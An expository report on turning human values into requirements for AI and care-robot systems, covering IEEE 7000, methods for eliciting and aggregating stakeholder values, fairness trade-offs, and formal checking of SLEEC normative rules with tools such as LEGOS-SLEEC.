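In the next stage, the team translates each pair of core value and quality into an "ethical value requirement", which can call for organisational as well as technical measures. For example, an app with a button for summoning staff helps only if the shop employs enough people to respond. Winkler describes the standard's own technical example, an airport body scanner. The core value is privacy, and one quality that supports it is not exposing passengers' figures. The ethical value requirement is that the system shall protect the privacy of passengers' body images. The team then derives the system requirement that the scanner display suspected contraband on a generic outline of a body. Winkler considers even this too broad to build from,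 because it leaves open, for instance, how much metal counts as suspicious.

Finally, the team chooses design measures based on risk. For each ethical value requirement, it identifies threats, meaning anything that could prevent the system from meeting the requirement. It then selects a control, which is a technical feature or an organisational rule, to deal with each threat. The generic outline, for example, is a control that prevents the operator from seeing a passenger's body. A copy of the original image in the machine's memory is a separate threat and needs its own control, such as deletion after every scan. Where a lot is at stake, the team also estimates each threat's likelihood and potential damage, and records the risk that remains.

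Throughout, the team keeps a Value Register, a numbered record that traces each core value to its controls. If a value does not materialise in use, or an unexpected one appears, the team can record that too and repeat the analysis. The register should let outsiders see the organisation's choices. However, Winkler observes that the managers responsible for a project must approve what it discloses, and that stakeholders receive information according to their "need to know". A company could therefore follow the procedure and still withhold an unflattering ranking from the people it affects.

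IEEE acknowledges that using the standard cannot guarantee an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people involved. It also acknowledges that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms that apply values such as fairness. According to IEEE, the standard works best when the context is known, as with a care robot for a nursing home or a chatbot that gives medical advice, and less well for a generic camera or computer chip. By the same reasoning, it should be hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, whose developer cannot list the settings in which people will use it.

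### What three moral theories elicit

The three philosophical questions are the most unusual part of the standard, and there is some evidence of what they contribute. Bednar and Spiekermann (2022), in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, asked 71 master's students in information systems to analyse a product. In one term, 24 considered a smart teddy bear and 12 considered an app for bicycle couriers, both fictitious. In the next, 35 worked mostly in pairs on a real start-up's platform for online medical consultations. All had about six hours of teaching on utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, and then applied the theories in that order.

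They produced 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues. Two coders sorted these into 113 different values: 25 intrinsic ones, which people want for their own sake; 41 instrumental ones, which serve something else; and 47 virtues.

| Theory | Ideas | Different values | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 583 | 78 | Instrumental values (47.3%), just ahead of intrinsic ones (46.7%) |
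| Virtue ethics | 386 | 79 | Virtues (66.3%) |
| Duty ethics | 295 | 74 | Intrinsic values (56.9%) |

Utilitarianism yielded the most ideas, but many concerned familiar subjects such as health, privacy and profit. Virtue ethics yielded ideas that published lists of AI principles tend to omit. Students wondered whether a child with a constant digital companion would become less courageous, and whether video consultations would make doctors more considerate. Duty ethics yielded many of the same ideas but added equality and freedom. For each product, the students covered nearly all of the 11 themes that recur in published AI guidelines, and went well beyond them.

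About half of the ideas concerned the well-being of individuals, and only 10.5% concerned purely social values. Very few concerned the environment, and none of those were for the medical platform. A team that relied on the three questions alone would probably neglect social and environmental values too.

The study gives fair support to the claim that different theories prompt different kinds of ideas, but the task itself partly produces this result, since a question about character naturally elicits virtues. Duty ethics produced the fewest ideas, and the pilot studies are evidence against attributing this to its position in the session. Students used it last in the main study, when they may have been running out of ideas, but it also produced the fewest in the pilots, both when it came second and when each participant used only one theory. A more serious limitation is that the students imagined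 what children, couriers and patients would care about, and nobody asked those people. A large number of ideas also doesn't necessarily make a good set of requirements.

Spiekermann and Winkler's related claim that the method detects ten times as many harms to values as ordinary development needs more caution. The comparison used the same three products for both approaches. The students first planned each product by looking at technological developments and competitors, and only afterwards received the lectures on ethics and the questions about harm, so they could be expected to find more harms the second time.

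### Where the standard has been used

Few uses of the standard are documented, and most accounts come from people who helped write it. Spiekermann and Winkler report that at the medical start-up, the business purpose was already fixed and the managers were not willing to change much in response to the ethical analysis. They conclude that teams should start as early as possible. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann that the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, and that he would definitely use it again. The City of Vienna announced in 2024 that it would apply the method to its online portal for residents.

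Such organisations need people who can run the process. The standard provides for a "value lead" who understands engineering, management and ethics, but Winkler, who was in the working group, is not sure where companies would find or train one. He also ran an experiment on the step from values to requirements. Participants who started from values in the standard's sense wrote significantly fewer functional requirements than those who started from goals or user requirements. Starting from values may simply lead people to think about how a system should behave rather than what it should do, but a development team still needs someone to write the functional requirements.

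## Conflicts between values and between stakeholders

Requirements often conflict because the values behind them do. A care home resident may want staff to stay out of her room and also want them to rush in if she falls, so two values of one person conflict. Residents may rank privacy above safety while the night staff rank safety above privacy, which is a conflict between groups. Or the residents and the manager may both put privacy first, but the residents mean a say over who comes in and the manager means keeping records away from outsiders. They then hold the same value but read it in incompatible ways. (Rules can also contradict each other logically, which software can check.)

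The resident who wants both privacy and help can judge a compromise herself, such as a door that opens to staff when a sensor detects a fall, but when groups rank values differently, whoever chooses the compromise is deciding for other people. Conflicting readings of the same value are the easiest to miss, because a questionnaire would show the residents and the manager in full agreement. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, give the example of security, which some people associate with gun control and others with being able to defend themselves with guns. Users can also understand a value differently from the way a system operationalises it. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), a study of algorithms that assign students to schools, cites earlier research in which this difference caused tension.

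### Two measures of fairness

Some interpretations of the same value are mathematically incompatible. Suppose a care company has 100 female and 100 male residents and buys software to predict who will fall in the coming year. Everyone the software flags gets a motion sensor in the bedroom, which helps people who would fall and needlessly intrudes on people who would not. Suppose also that 50 of the women and 20 of the men will fall.

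| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who will fall | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Residents who will not fall | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, flagged | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Share of all flags that are correct | 80% | 50% |

The software is fair if fairness means equal error rates, because it catches the same share of falls in both groups and burdens the same share of people who don't need a sensor. But it is unfair to men if a flag should be equally reliable for everyone, since half of the men with sensors don't need them.

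The company could make the men's flags 80% correct by cutting their false flags from 16 to 4. But then only 5% of the men who would not fall would get a sensor, compared with 20% of the women who would not fall. The company could also lower the women's figure to 5% and keep their flags 80% correct, but then it would have to miss four out of five of the women's falls.

The general relation is:

f = t × b/(1 − b) × (1 − c)/c

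Here b is the share of the group who will fall (the base rate), t is the share of those people whom the software flags, c is the share of flags that are correct, and f is the share of the remaining residents whom it wrongly flags. If t and c are the same for both groups but b differs, f must differ too, unless the software never raises a false flag or never flags anyone who will fall.

Herrmann and colleagues observe that different notions of fairness can be inherently incompatible, so pursuing one means compromising on others. A requirement that the software "be fair to men and women" therefore leaves the programmer to choose the measure of fairness. The company would do better to ask the residents which complaint they find more serious and write the corresponding measure into the requirement.

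### Flagging conflicts for discussion

Engineers with hundreds of requirements need a way to find the ones that stakeholders should discuss. *HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) offers one for systems that continuously collect data about people's activities, such as a factory system that tracks workers' positions so that robots don't hit them.

The engineers first rewrite each requirement in a restricted form of English. Each sentence has an optional opening condition, an actor, a word such as "shall", one of 87 permitted verbs in a fixed pattern, and a list of the stakeholders concerned. The main example requires that the system shall track a shop floor worker's location with a GPS sensor while the worker is in a dangerous area, and it lists the worker, the manager and the product owner as stakeholders.

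Each stakeholder then chooses from the 56 specific values that Schwartz grouped under his broader types and writes a sentence explaining the choice. The worker chooses freedom because they do not want the system to identify them. The manager chooses authority because the data will help determine who was accountable for an accident. The product owner chooses health to protect the workers.

Schwartz also mapped the 56 values as points, with conflicting values far apart, as on his circle. The conflict score for two stakeholders is the straight-line distance between their values on this map, rescaled from 0 to 1. The worker and the manager score 0.55, in the top quarter of possible scores, while the manager and the product owner score about 0.27. A dashboard averages the scores for all pairs of stakeholders and highlights the requirement in a stronger red when the average is higher.

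This method works for conflicts between groups that name different values, but it misses conflicts between people who interpret the same value differently, because any two people who choose the same value score 0. The average can also hide a lone dissenter. If nine stakeholders choose one value and a tenth chooses another at a distance of 0.9, only nine of the 45 pairs conflict, and the average is 0.18. The engineers would have to open the detailed view to see this. The written reasons are probably more useful than the score, since the engineers can learn from them what each person wants from the particular requirement.

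Pfister and colleagues built the restricted language from 92 requirements in five public datasets, then tried to express others in it.

| Test set | Requirements | Fully expressed | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the same five datasets | 25 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| Other public datasets | 84 | 66 | 15 | 3 |
| A drone system | 20 | 13 | 7 | 0 |

Pfister and colleagues report over 96% success in their conclusion, but that figure covers only the set of 84 and counts partly expressed requirements as successes. Across all three sets, the language fully expressed 76% of the requirements. The drone requirements were somewhat artificial because a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted 20 of them. Two people who knew the drone system accepted ten of these unchanged and four after small edits, and the researchers replaced the other six.

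Seventeen people, eight of them researchers, then tried the language and looked at the dashboard. Sixteen thought it quite or extremely likely that the dashboard would make conflicts easier to detect, although several had trouble writing correct sentences in the language. Nobody checked whether the requirements with high scores were the ones stakeholders disagreed about. Pfister and colleagues call the score a naive baseline and warn that a low score is not evidence of agreement. They recommend using it to decide what to discuss first, and the evidence doesn't support using it for more than that.

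### Value dams and value flows

Another approach is to ask people about features instead of values. Jessica Miller, Batya Friedman and two colleagues proposed this in 2007 after working on a corporation's groupware (software for shared work). *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) describes that project as an example of stakeholders with conflicting views on similar values.

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) explains that a value dam rules out options that even a small fraction of people strongly oppose. A value flow directs designers towards options that many people find valuable. *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018) describes both in terms of the percentage of stakeholders who object or approve, so designers have to set a threshold for each. For example, the care home might survey 40 residents, drop any feature that at least four strongly oppose,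 and adopt any other feature that at least 24 welcome.

| Feature | Welcome it | Strongly object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A panel showing who is at the door | 30 | 0 | Adopt |
| A camera in every bedroom | 26 | 6 | Drop |
| An online log of visits for relatives | 28 | 2 | Adopt |

A majority would have voted to install the cameras. The method treats strong objections differently from mild approval, which is reasonable when most people would lose little without a feature and a few would suffer from it.

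Counting responses can lead to the wrong decision about the log. Suppose the two objectors have relatives who have taken money from them and could use the log to find out when they are alone. Their objection should outweigh the convenience of the other 28, but it falls below the threshold. Herrmann and colleagues make the general criticism that dams and flows aggregate responses without accounting for unequal power or for ethically relevant differences between groups. Power also affects how people respond. A care assistant who thinks the manager will read the forms may not tick "strongly object". In a survey of staff, a few senior people who dislike having their own visits logged could block a feature that protects residents.

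Lowering the threshold to a single objection would protect the two residents but also let anyone veto any feature. The home needs to know why people object. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) reports that Manders-Huits, Jacobs and Huldtgren recommend using an explicit ethical framework to separate moral values from preferences. With a framework, the home could decide in advance that a credible risk of abuse blocks a feature, however few people raise it. It could also keep the log but remove the times of visits, because a value dam can limit a feature without banning it. Someone would still have to choose the framework, and the residents may disagree about that too.

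### Combining several value systems into one

Some researchers would rather compute a compromise. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, represent a person's value system by two sets of numbers. One records how far each action promotes or harms each value, from −1 to 1. The other records how strongly the person prefers one value to another, from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. For each number, the method finds the consensus x that minimises

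(w₁|x₁ − x|^p + w₂|x₂ − x|^p + … + wₙ|xₙ − x|^p)^(1/p)

where x₁ to xₙ are the answers of the n people and w₁ to wₙ are the weights given to them. The technique is called lp-regression. The parameter p, which can be any number from 1 upwards, determines how much large disagreements count. At p = 1, the method minimises the total distance between the consensus and people's answers. As p rises, the largest gaps matter more, and at p = ∞ only the single largest gap matters.

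Suppose that five people at the care home say how strongly they prefer privacy to safety. A night nurse answers 0.2, two relatives 0.3 each, the manager 0.4 and a resident 0.9. With equal weights, the results are:

| p | Consensus | Total of the gaps | Largest gap | Value ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Safety |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.48 | Safety |
| ∞ | 0.55 | 1.35 | 0.35 | Privacy |

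At p = 1 the consensus is the median, so the resident has little influence. If the resident had answered 0.5 instead of 0.9, the consensus would have been the same. At p = 2 the consensus is the ordinary average. At p = ∞ it is halfway between the lowest and highest answers, which reverses the ranking here.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian, because p = ∞ protects the worst-off member of the group. But "worst-off" here means furthest from the consensus, not most harmed by the decision, so the egalitarian rule protects whoever holds the unusual view. If four residents answered 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, and a manager who wanted cameras everywhere answered 0.1, the rule would give 0.45 and put safety first. It also rewards exaggeration, because the resident in the first example could move the consensus from 0.55 to 0.60 by answering 1.0.

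The word "utilitarian" is also imprecise, and a committee that asked for "the utilitarian option" could get the result of either of two methods. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages the weights that stakeholders give to different considerations, and shows that this maximises utilitarian welfare. Lera-Leri and colleagues get an average at p = 2, not p = 1. The heart transplantation paper measures a person's welfare by how good the outcome is according to that person's weights, while Lera-Leri and colleagues measure it by how close the consensus is to that person's answer.

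*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares two rules for combining people's benefits, adding them and multiplying them (the Nash product). If one plan gives two people benefits of 9 and 1 and another gives them 4 each, the first plan has the higher sum (10 against 8) and the second has the higher product (16 against 9). The paper finds that people consider the product more intuitive, although the sum has been the default. On a collection of moral decisions called Value Kaleidoscope, the two rules disagreed in only 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5%), but a designer cannot tell in advance whether a particular dispute is one of the exceptions.

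Weights can matter as much as p. Lera-Leri and colleagues applied their method to survey data from 34 European countries, comparing religiosity with permissiveness. With equal weights and p = 1, the preference for religiosity was 0.504, close to indifference. Weighting countries by population lowered it to 0.444 and put permissiveness first, because large countries such as Germany and France favour permissiveness. At p = ∞ the weights drop out of the calculation, so the preference for religiosity was 0.58 either way, halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22. The researchers present this as an illustration of the method, not a finding about Europe.

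Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = 1 where participation is high and representative, and p = ∞ for decisions that matter greatly to a minority and little to most voters, such as replacing stairs with ramps. Intermediate values of p could help when turnout is biased. In Paris, for example, only about 6.5% of residents voted on the city's participatory budget in 2023, and elsewhere low turnout has favoured wealthier citizens. However, the right intermediate value is hard to find, and the method does not specify how to choose it.

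They also warn against averaging opposing interpretations of a value. If one person thinks that gun control fully promotes security (1) and another thinks that it fully undermines security (−1), the average is 0, which implies a consensus that gun control has no bearing on security, even though neither person believes that. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest splitting the value into "public security" and "personal security", so that people disagree about how to rank the two values rather than about what "security" means.

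### Several agreements instead of one

A single consensus may represent nobody well. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado et al., 2026) therefore lets people form groups, each with its own agreement. Every participant has a limit on how far the agreement may move from their own views. The algorithm links people whose views are close enough for both, moves linked people's views towards each other step by step, and cuts a link when the gap exceeds either person's limit. Each cluster that remains connected is a group.

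They tested it on the value systems of 876 people who had evaluated six energy policies for Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The tightest limits produced 45 groups, many with only one person, and progressively looser limits produced eight, three and one. When there were eight groups, one ranked becoming a sustainable energy provider for the whole country first and another ranked it last. The agreements were generally closer to participants' own views than those produced by lp-regression.

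That improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because smaller groups of similar people tend to be closer to their own average. The researchers also set the limits on compromise from the distances between people's views, without asking participants how far they would compromise. The more basic difficulty is that a municipality with eight agreements still has to adopt an energy policy. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different policies for different areas, which works when groups live apart and the policy can vary by place. Likewise, the care home can give each resident a separate door setting, but it has to make one decision for everyone about a camera in the shared corridor.

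### What negotiation can settle

Negotiation works best on conflicts that come from a particular design. The factory worker did not want the system to identify them, and the manager wanted to find out who was accountable after an accident. The system could track numbered tags and keep the list of names sealed unless there is an accident, which would give both of them most of what they wrote down without either having to change their values. Discussion can also reveal that people have been using the same word to mean different things. Abia Alonso and colleagues note that even unfinished deliberation can produce agreement on what the concepts mean, which makes any later vote or calculation easier to interpret.

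Face-to-face discussion can lead to groupthink and polarisation, and a worker might not contradict a manager who is present. The Delphi method reduces these problems by having people answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds and revise their views between rounds. It takes longer than a single survey, but it suits workplaces where some stakeholders depend on others for their jobs.

But the manager may also want to use the location data to discipline slow workers, while the workers want nobody to use it that way. In that case, the two sides understand each other perfectly, but no design gives both what they want. A calculation only moves the decision earlier, to when someone chooses the weights, the value of p or the threshold for a dam. McKinlay and colleagues consider the choice of aggregation method itself a value judgement, and warn that the values of owners and designers may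 be over-represented compared with those of less powerful users. They call for openness about how the choice was made.

Someone also has to decide whose answers to include. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) points out that value sensitive design lets the researcher decide which stakeholders take priority. In theory, everyone on Earth could count as an indirect stakeholder. If the factory surveys managers and engineers but not the cleaners who cross the same floor at night, no value of p will account for the cleaners' views.

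Failing to agree also favours one side. If the tracking system is already running, the manager can let the talks drag on while the workers lose some privacy every day. The parties could settle in advance what happens if they fail to agree, for instance that the system stays off except in areas where robots are moving. That default favours the workers, while leaving the system on favours the manager, and the factory's owners, its regulator or a works council has to choose between them and be accountable for the choice.

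## Writing values as rules and checking them automatically

People who agree about values can still write requirements that contradict each other. A lawyer and a nurse might each add a sensible rule for a care robot without noticing that the robot cannot obey both if a fall and a fire happen together. Software can find such contradictions if people write the rules in a language with an exact meaning. One such language is for SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues proposed a way to draw up these rules, and researchers, many of them at the universities of York and Toronto, have since built tools to check them.

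### Rules with exceptions

A common example is a healthcare robot that should open the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, it should leave them closed and explain why. In a version in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), the robot should still open them if the undressed user is highly distressed.

Logicians often read "p unless q" as "p or q", but when a rule has two exceptions, the result of this reading depends on how the exceptions are grouped. SLEEC researchers therefore adopt the convention that the last listed exception that applies takes precedence. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) follows this convention in translating the curtain rule into a formula in ordinary logic. Under the formula, a dressed user who asks for open curtains always gets them, and an undressed user gets them only if highly distressed.

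The rule language has two kinds of terms. An event, such as a smoke alarm going off or the robot making a call, happens at an instant, and its name begins with a capital letter. A measure, such as whether the user is busy, is something the robot can look up at any moment, and its name begins with a lowercase letter. Each rule has the form "when trigger then response". The writer can add a time limit with "within" and exceptions with "unless".

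Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give three rules for ALMI, a prototype robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. With slightly simpler names, they are:

| | Rule | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | when MealTime then TellUser within 10 minutes, unless userBusy then RemindLater | When it is time to eat, tell the user within ten minutes. If the user is busy, put off the reminder. |
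| R2 | when SmokeAlarm then CallForHelp within 2 minutes | When the smoke alarm goes off, call for help within two minutes. |
| R3 | when PersonOnFloor then CallForHelp within 4 minutes, unless not userAssents then not CallForHelp within 4 minutes | When someone is lying on the floor, call for help within four minutes. If that person has not agreed to a call, do not make one for four minutes. |

Stakeholders derive a rule like R3 from a principle, here the user's autonomy, by choosing something observable to stand in for it. In this case they choose the user's assent, which the robot can detect through speech recognition. This choice is a judgement that others can dispute, like any step from a value to a requirement. Stakeholders may also find that the robot lacks an ability it needs. Calinescu and colleagues hold that if stakeholders cannot find a workable combination of abilities and rules,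 cancelling the robot is a valid outcome.

### What a satisfiability checker does

A satisfiability checker takes a set of logical statements and searches for a situation in which all of them are true. If it finds one, it returns it as an example. If there is none, some checkers can also return a proof that shows which statements cause the contradiction. For SLEEC rules, a situation is a timeline that lists the events and the values of the measures at each moment.

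*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses this technique to build LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that turns most of its checks into simple questions about timelines.

| Problem | Question for the checker | Answer that reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Can this rule's trigger occur while the robot obeys every rule? | No |
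| Redundancy | Can the robot break this rule while obeying all the others? | No |
| Over-restrictiveness | Can the robot achieve a stated purpose while obeying every rule? | No |
| Insufficiency | Can a stated harm occur while the robot obeys every rule? | Yes |

Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a dressed user's request, and another forbids it to open them within 40 minutes of any request. Whenever a dressed user asks, the robot has to break one of the rules. This is a vacuous conflict, because the robot can obey both rules only if no dressed user ever asks, in which case the first rule never applies.

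In a situational conflict, the robot can usually follow the rule, but after a certain sequence of events, triggering the rule makes a violation unavoidable. Such conflicts are harder to find because the checker has to look for a past in which the robot has broken no rule but after which every possible future includes a violation. Feng and colleagues simplify the search by looking for cases in which bans cover all the time left for a required action. Any conflict this method finds is genuine, but it does not look for conflicts they call "transitive", in which no response is directly blocked. Finding no conflicts therefore does not prove that the rules have no situational conflicts.

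### A fall and a fire

R2 and R3 have a situational conflict. If the user falls at minute 0 and refuses a call for help, R3 forbids a call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm then goes off at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3. The ban covers that whole period, so the robot must break one of the rules.

More generally, an alarm t minutes after the fall requires a call between minutes t and t + 2. The ban covers that whole period if t + 2 ≤ 4, so any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall causes a conflict. If the alarm goes off at minute 3, the robot can wait for the ban to end and call before minute 5.

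Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which always leaves the robot time to call when the alarm sounds after the fall. The rules can still conflict if the alarm comes first. R2 allows two minutes, so the robot may not have called yet when, a minute after the alarm, the user falls and refuses help. The one-minute ban then takes up the rest of the time R2 allows. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm avoids this conflict, but R2 does not require it to do so.

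The shorter ban also has a drawback that the checker doesn't measure. If there is no fire, the user's refusal is now respected for one minute instead of four. By the checks, this is an improvement because the rules conflict less often, but the user may not see it that way. Calinescu and colleagues also describe run-time controls that give the smoke alarm priority over the ban, which would allow the longer ban to stay in force whenever there is no fire.

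R3 has another fault that doesn't depend on the other rules. An unconscious person cannot assent, so R3 forbids the robot from calling for help even when the person may need it urgently. LEGOS-SLEEC reports this as over-restrictiveness, because the rules prevent the robot from doing something it is there to do. The repair limits the ban to responsive users. The robot then needs a way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and waiting for a reply. The tool can find this fault only if somebody has listed helping an unresponsive person among the robot's purposes.

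### What the tools have found

The early tools compared rules two at a time. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) translated the rules into a process algebra, a mathematical notation for sequences of events, and used existing software to look for conflicting and redundant pairs. The SLEEC-TK toolkit, described in *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024), automates this work. LEGOS-SLEEC checks all the rules together, so it can find problems that involve three or more.

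Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including the ALMI robot, a drone that looks for diseased trees, and a system that monitors drivers' attention. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules for these systems and reviewed them by hand. The tool then checked each system's rules in less than a minute. In total, it found 20 situational conflicts, eight redundancies, two cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency, but no vacuous conflicts. These figures add up to 68, though the paper's abstract gives 62. The rule writers dismissed six other warnings of insufficiency as spurious.

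More than half of the problems were therefore harms that the rules failed to prevent, and the most common remedy, in 60% of cases, was to add a rule. Some warnings led the rule writers to debate values, such as whether letting patients disconnect the sensors that track their health is bad behaviour at all. These results are good evidence that the tool finds real problems that careful people miss. The rule writers did not help develop the method, but they were co-authors of the paper, so the results are weaker evidence that the tool would help others as much.

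The checker found no vacuous conflicts at first, but it had missed some because it treats names as arbitrary labels. For example, it does not detect the conflict between a rule that mutes notifications when the battery is low and another that sends the user a warning at the same moment. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), Feng, Marsso and colleagues asked a language model to suggest how the terms in the rules relate to each other. It proposed 103 relations for the same nine systems, and a majority of the non-technical reviewers accepted 53. With those relations added, the checker found six vacuous conflicts and seven more redundancies. Since the reviewers rejected almost half of the suggestions, the method depends on people who know the system well enough to recognise the wrong ones.

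In the same paper, a lawyer and a doctor wrote 57 rules for a robot that supports people with dementia. They followed a systematic procedure but had no automatic checks, and their rules contained 24 conflicts. When stakeholders used the full method, they removed every problem the tool found within three rounds, but this took at least twice as long.

### Repairing rules with language models

People still have to resolve a conflict after a tool finds it, and the tool's output can be hard to read. An early version of LEGOS-SLEEC listed the value of every measure at every moment. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, shortened the reports to include only the measures relevant to a conflict. In a small trial, a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved problems faster with the shorter reports, though they still had to work out the repairs themselves.

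*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) adds a language model to the older pairwise checker. The model receives the rules, their formal meaning, a description of the system and the sequence of events that leads to the conflict. It explains the conflict in ordinary language and suggests two repairs. The user chooses or adapts one and runs the checker again, so the check does not rely on the model's reasoning.

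Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried to fix four faults that the researchers had planted in a set of rules. With the model's help, both groups fixed all four, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25 minutes allowed. Without it, each group fixed only two. The participants found the explanations useful, though some of the suggested rules had syntax errors. Four sessions are too few to show how large the benefit is, and both groups did the session without the model second, when they may have been more tired.

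A more basic risk is that the easiest way to remove a conflict is to weaken or delete a rule. The checker will accept rules that let the robot ignore a refusal, as long as they are consistent. Researchers who repair other kinds of formal specification have begun to guard against this. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) tests, among other things, whether a model's repair reduces the diagnosed faults without reducing the number of goals. A similar test for SLEEC rules would reject a repair that deleted R3, but it would probably miss the change from four minutes to one, because the number of rules stays the same.

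Counterexamples seem to help language models as well as people. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tested a model on questions whose answers had to comply with a set of requirements. Its verified accuracy was 55.4% with no feedback, 80.0% when the feedback listed the requirements it had violated, and 98.5% when the feedback also included a counterexample from the solver. This supports Kleijwegt and colleagues' decision to give their model the sequence of events as well as the names of the conflicting rules, although the test did not involve repairing value rules.

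### A patient who changes consent

A list of rules does not record why each rule is there, so when rules conflict, it is difficult to decide which should take priority. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives the rules from a goal model. Its example is a body sensor network, in which sensors send a patient's vital signs to a central hub that uses them to detect signs of an emergency. The patient can consent to full or partial monitoring and change that choice later.

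The process begins with elicitation, in which engineers and stakeholders establish what the network should do, such as collect readings regularly and detect health risks. They also identify the principles at stake, here mainly privacy and autonomy, and decide how the network should adapt when circumstances change. For example, if a patient moves from full to partial consent, the network should collect only the vital signs the patient still allows.

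The engineers then draw a goal model with three kinds of goals. Functional goals cover the system's ordinary work, such as monitoring vital signs, normative goals express values, and adaptation goals describe how the system should change its behaviour. For the normative goal about consent, the engineers record that it comes from medical ethics, healthcare law and data-protection law, and that it serves autonomy, with consent as the observable proxy for autonomy. They break each goal down into tasks, such as explaining the purpose of the monitoring to the patient.

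An extension of LEGOS-SLEEC translates the goals and tasks into rules automatically. It uses a template with separate events for starting a task, carrying it out and completing it. If something can obstruct a task, the template produces a rule that forbids the system to carry out the task when the obstacle occurs. Two of the resulting rules, again with simpler names, are:

- when StartOutdoorTracking then TrackOutdoors within 300 seconds
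- when PartialConsentApplied then not TrackOutdoors

LEGOS-SLEEC reported a situational conflict between them. It can arise when the network is already monitoring a patient outdoors and the patient switches to partial consent, which does not cover outdoor tracking. If the network continues, it violates the new consent, but if it stops, it fails to meet its monitoring goal. The software that controls the network then has no action that satisfies both rules.

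Two requirements experts and the network's engineer met to negotiate a solution, using the goal model and the tool's report. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system and defeat its main purpose. The three agreed that under partial consent the network would anonymise the data and change how it transmitted them. They then removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after consent changed, revised the goal model and generated a new set of rules.

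This solution removes the conflict largely in favour of monitoring, and no patient took part in the negotiation. Someone who withdraws consent to outdoor tracking may want the tracking to stop, and anonymising the data may not satisfy them. Anonymous readings could also be less useful in an emergency, when somebody has to know whose they are. The goal model at least makes the decision easy to challenge, because it shows that the deleted requirement served the patient's autonomy.

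Silva Junior and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. Their single case study, on a network used in earlier SLEEC research, shows only that the process is feasible. Nobody held a similar negotiation without the goal model or the tool's report, so how much either contributed is unknown.

### What a consistent set of rules does not prove

Rules can be consistent and still fail to express the values behind them. The rule about partial consent has no time limit, and Feng and colleagues define the language so that a response without one applies only at the instant of the trigger. Read strictly, the rule forbids outdoor tracking at the moment the new consent takes effect and allows it again a second later. The patient presumably meant the ban to last longer, but a checker has no record of that intention.

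Ambiguous wording causes a similar problem, because whoever translates a requirement into logic may pick one reading without noticing the others. *Neurosymbolic Auditing* proposes having a language model translate each requirement several times independently and using a solver to test whether the translations are equivalent. If the translations keep differing, the engineers should clarify the wording. This check is sensible, but it cannot detect a clearly worded requirement that serves the wrong value.

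A consistent set of rules can also be incomplete, because the insufficiency check covers only the harms that somebody has written down. If nobody at the care home thinks of a visitor who pretends to be a nurse, the tool will not check whether the robot has a rule for that case. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they list how to decide when a set is sufficient as an open problem.

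The checker can also be wrong. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) re-encoded the SLEEC checks for a different solver and compared the answers. The discrepancies helped expose a few errors in the original translation into logic, including one involving two variables with the same name. Running two independent checkers is therefore worthwhile when a lot depends on the result.

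Even if the rules are right, the robot may not follow them. Engineers can separately check a model of its behaviour against the rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the robot must finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. In one sequence of events, the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, and the robot calls for help after five minutes, although R3 allows only four. The verification tool finds this sequence, and the engineers have to change the design.

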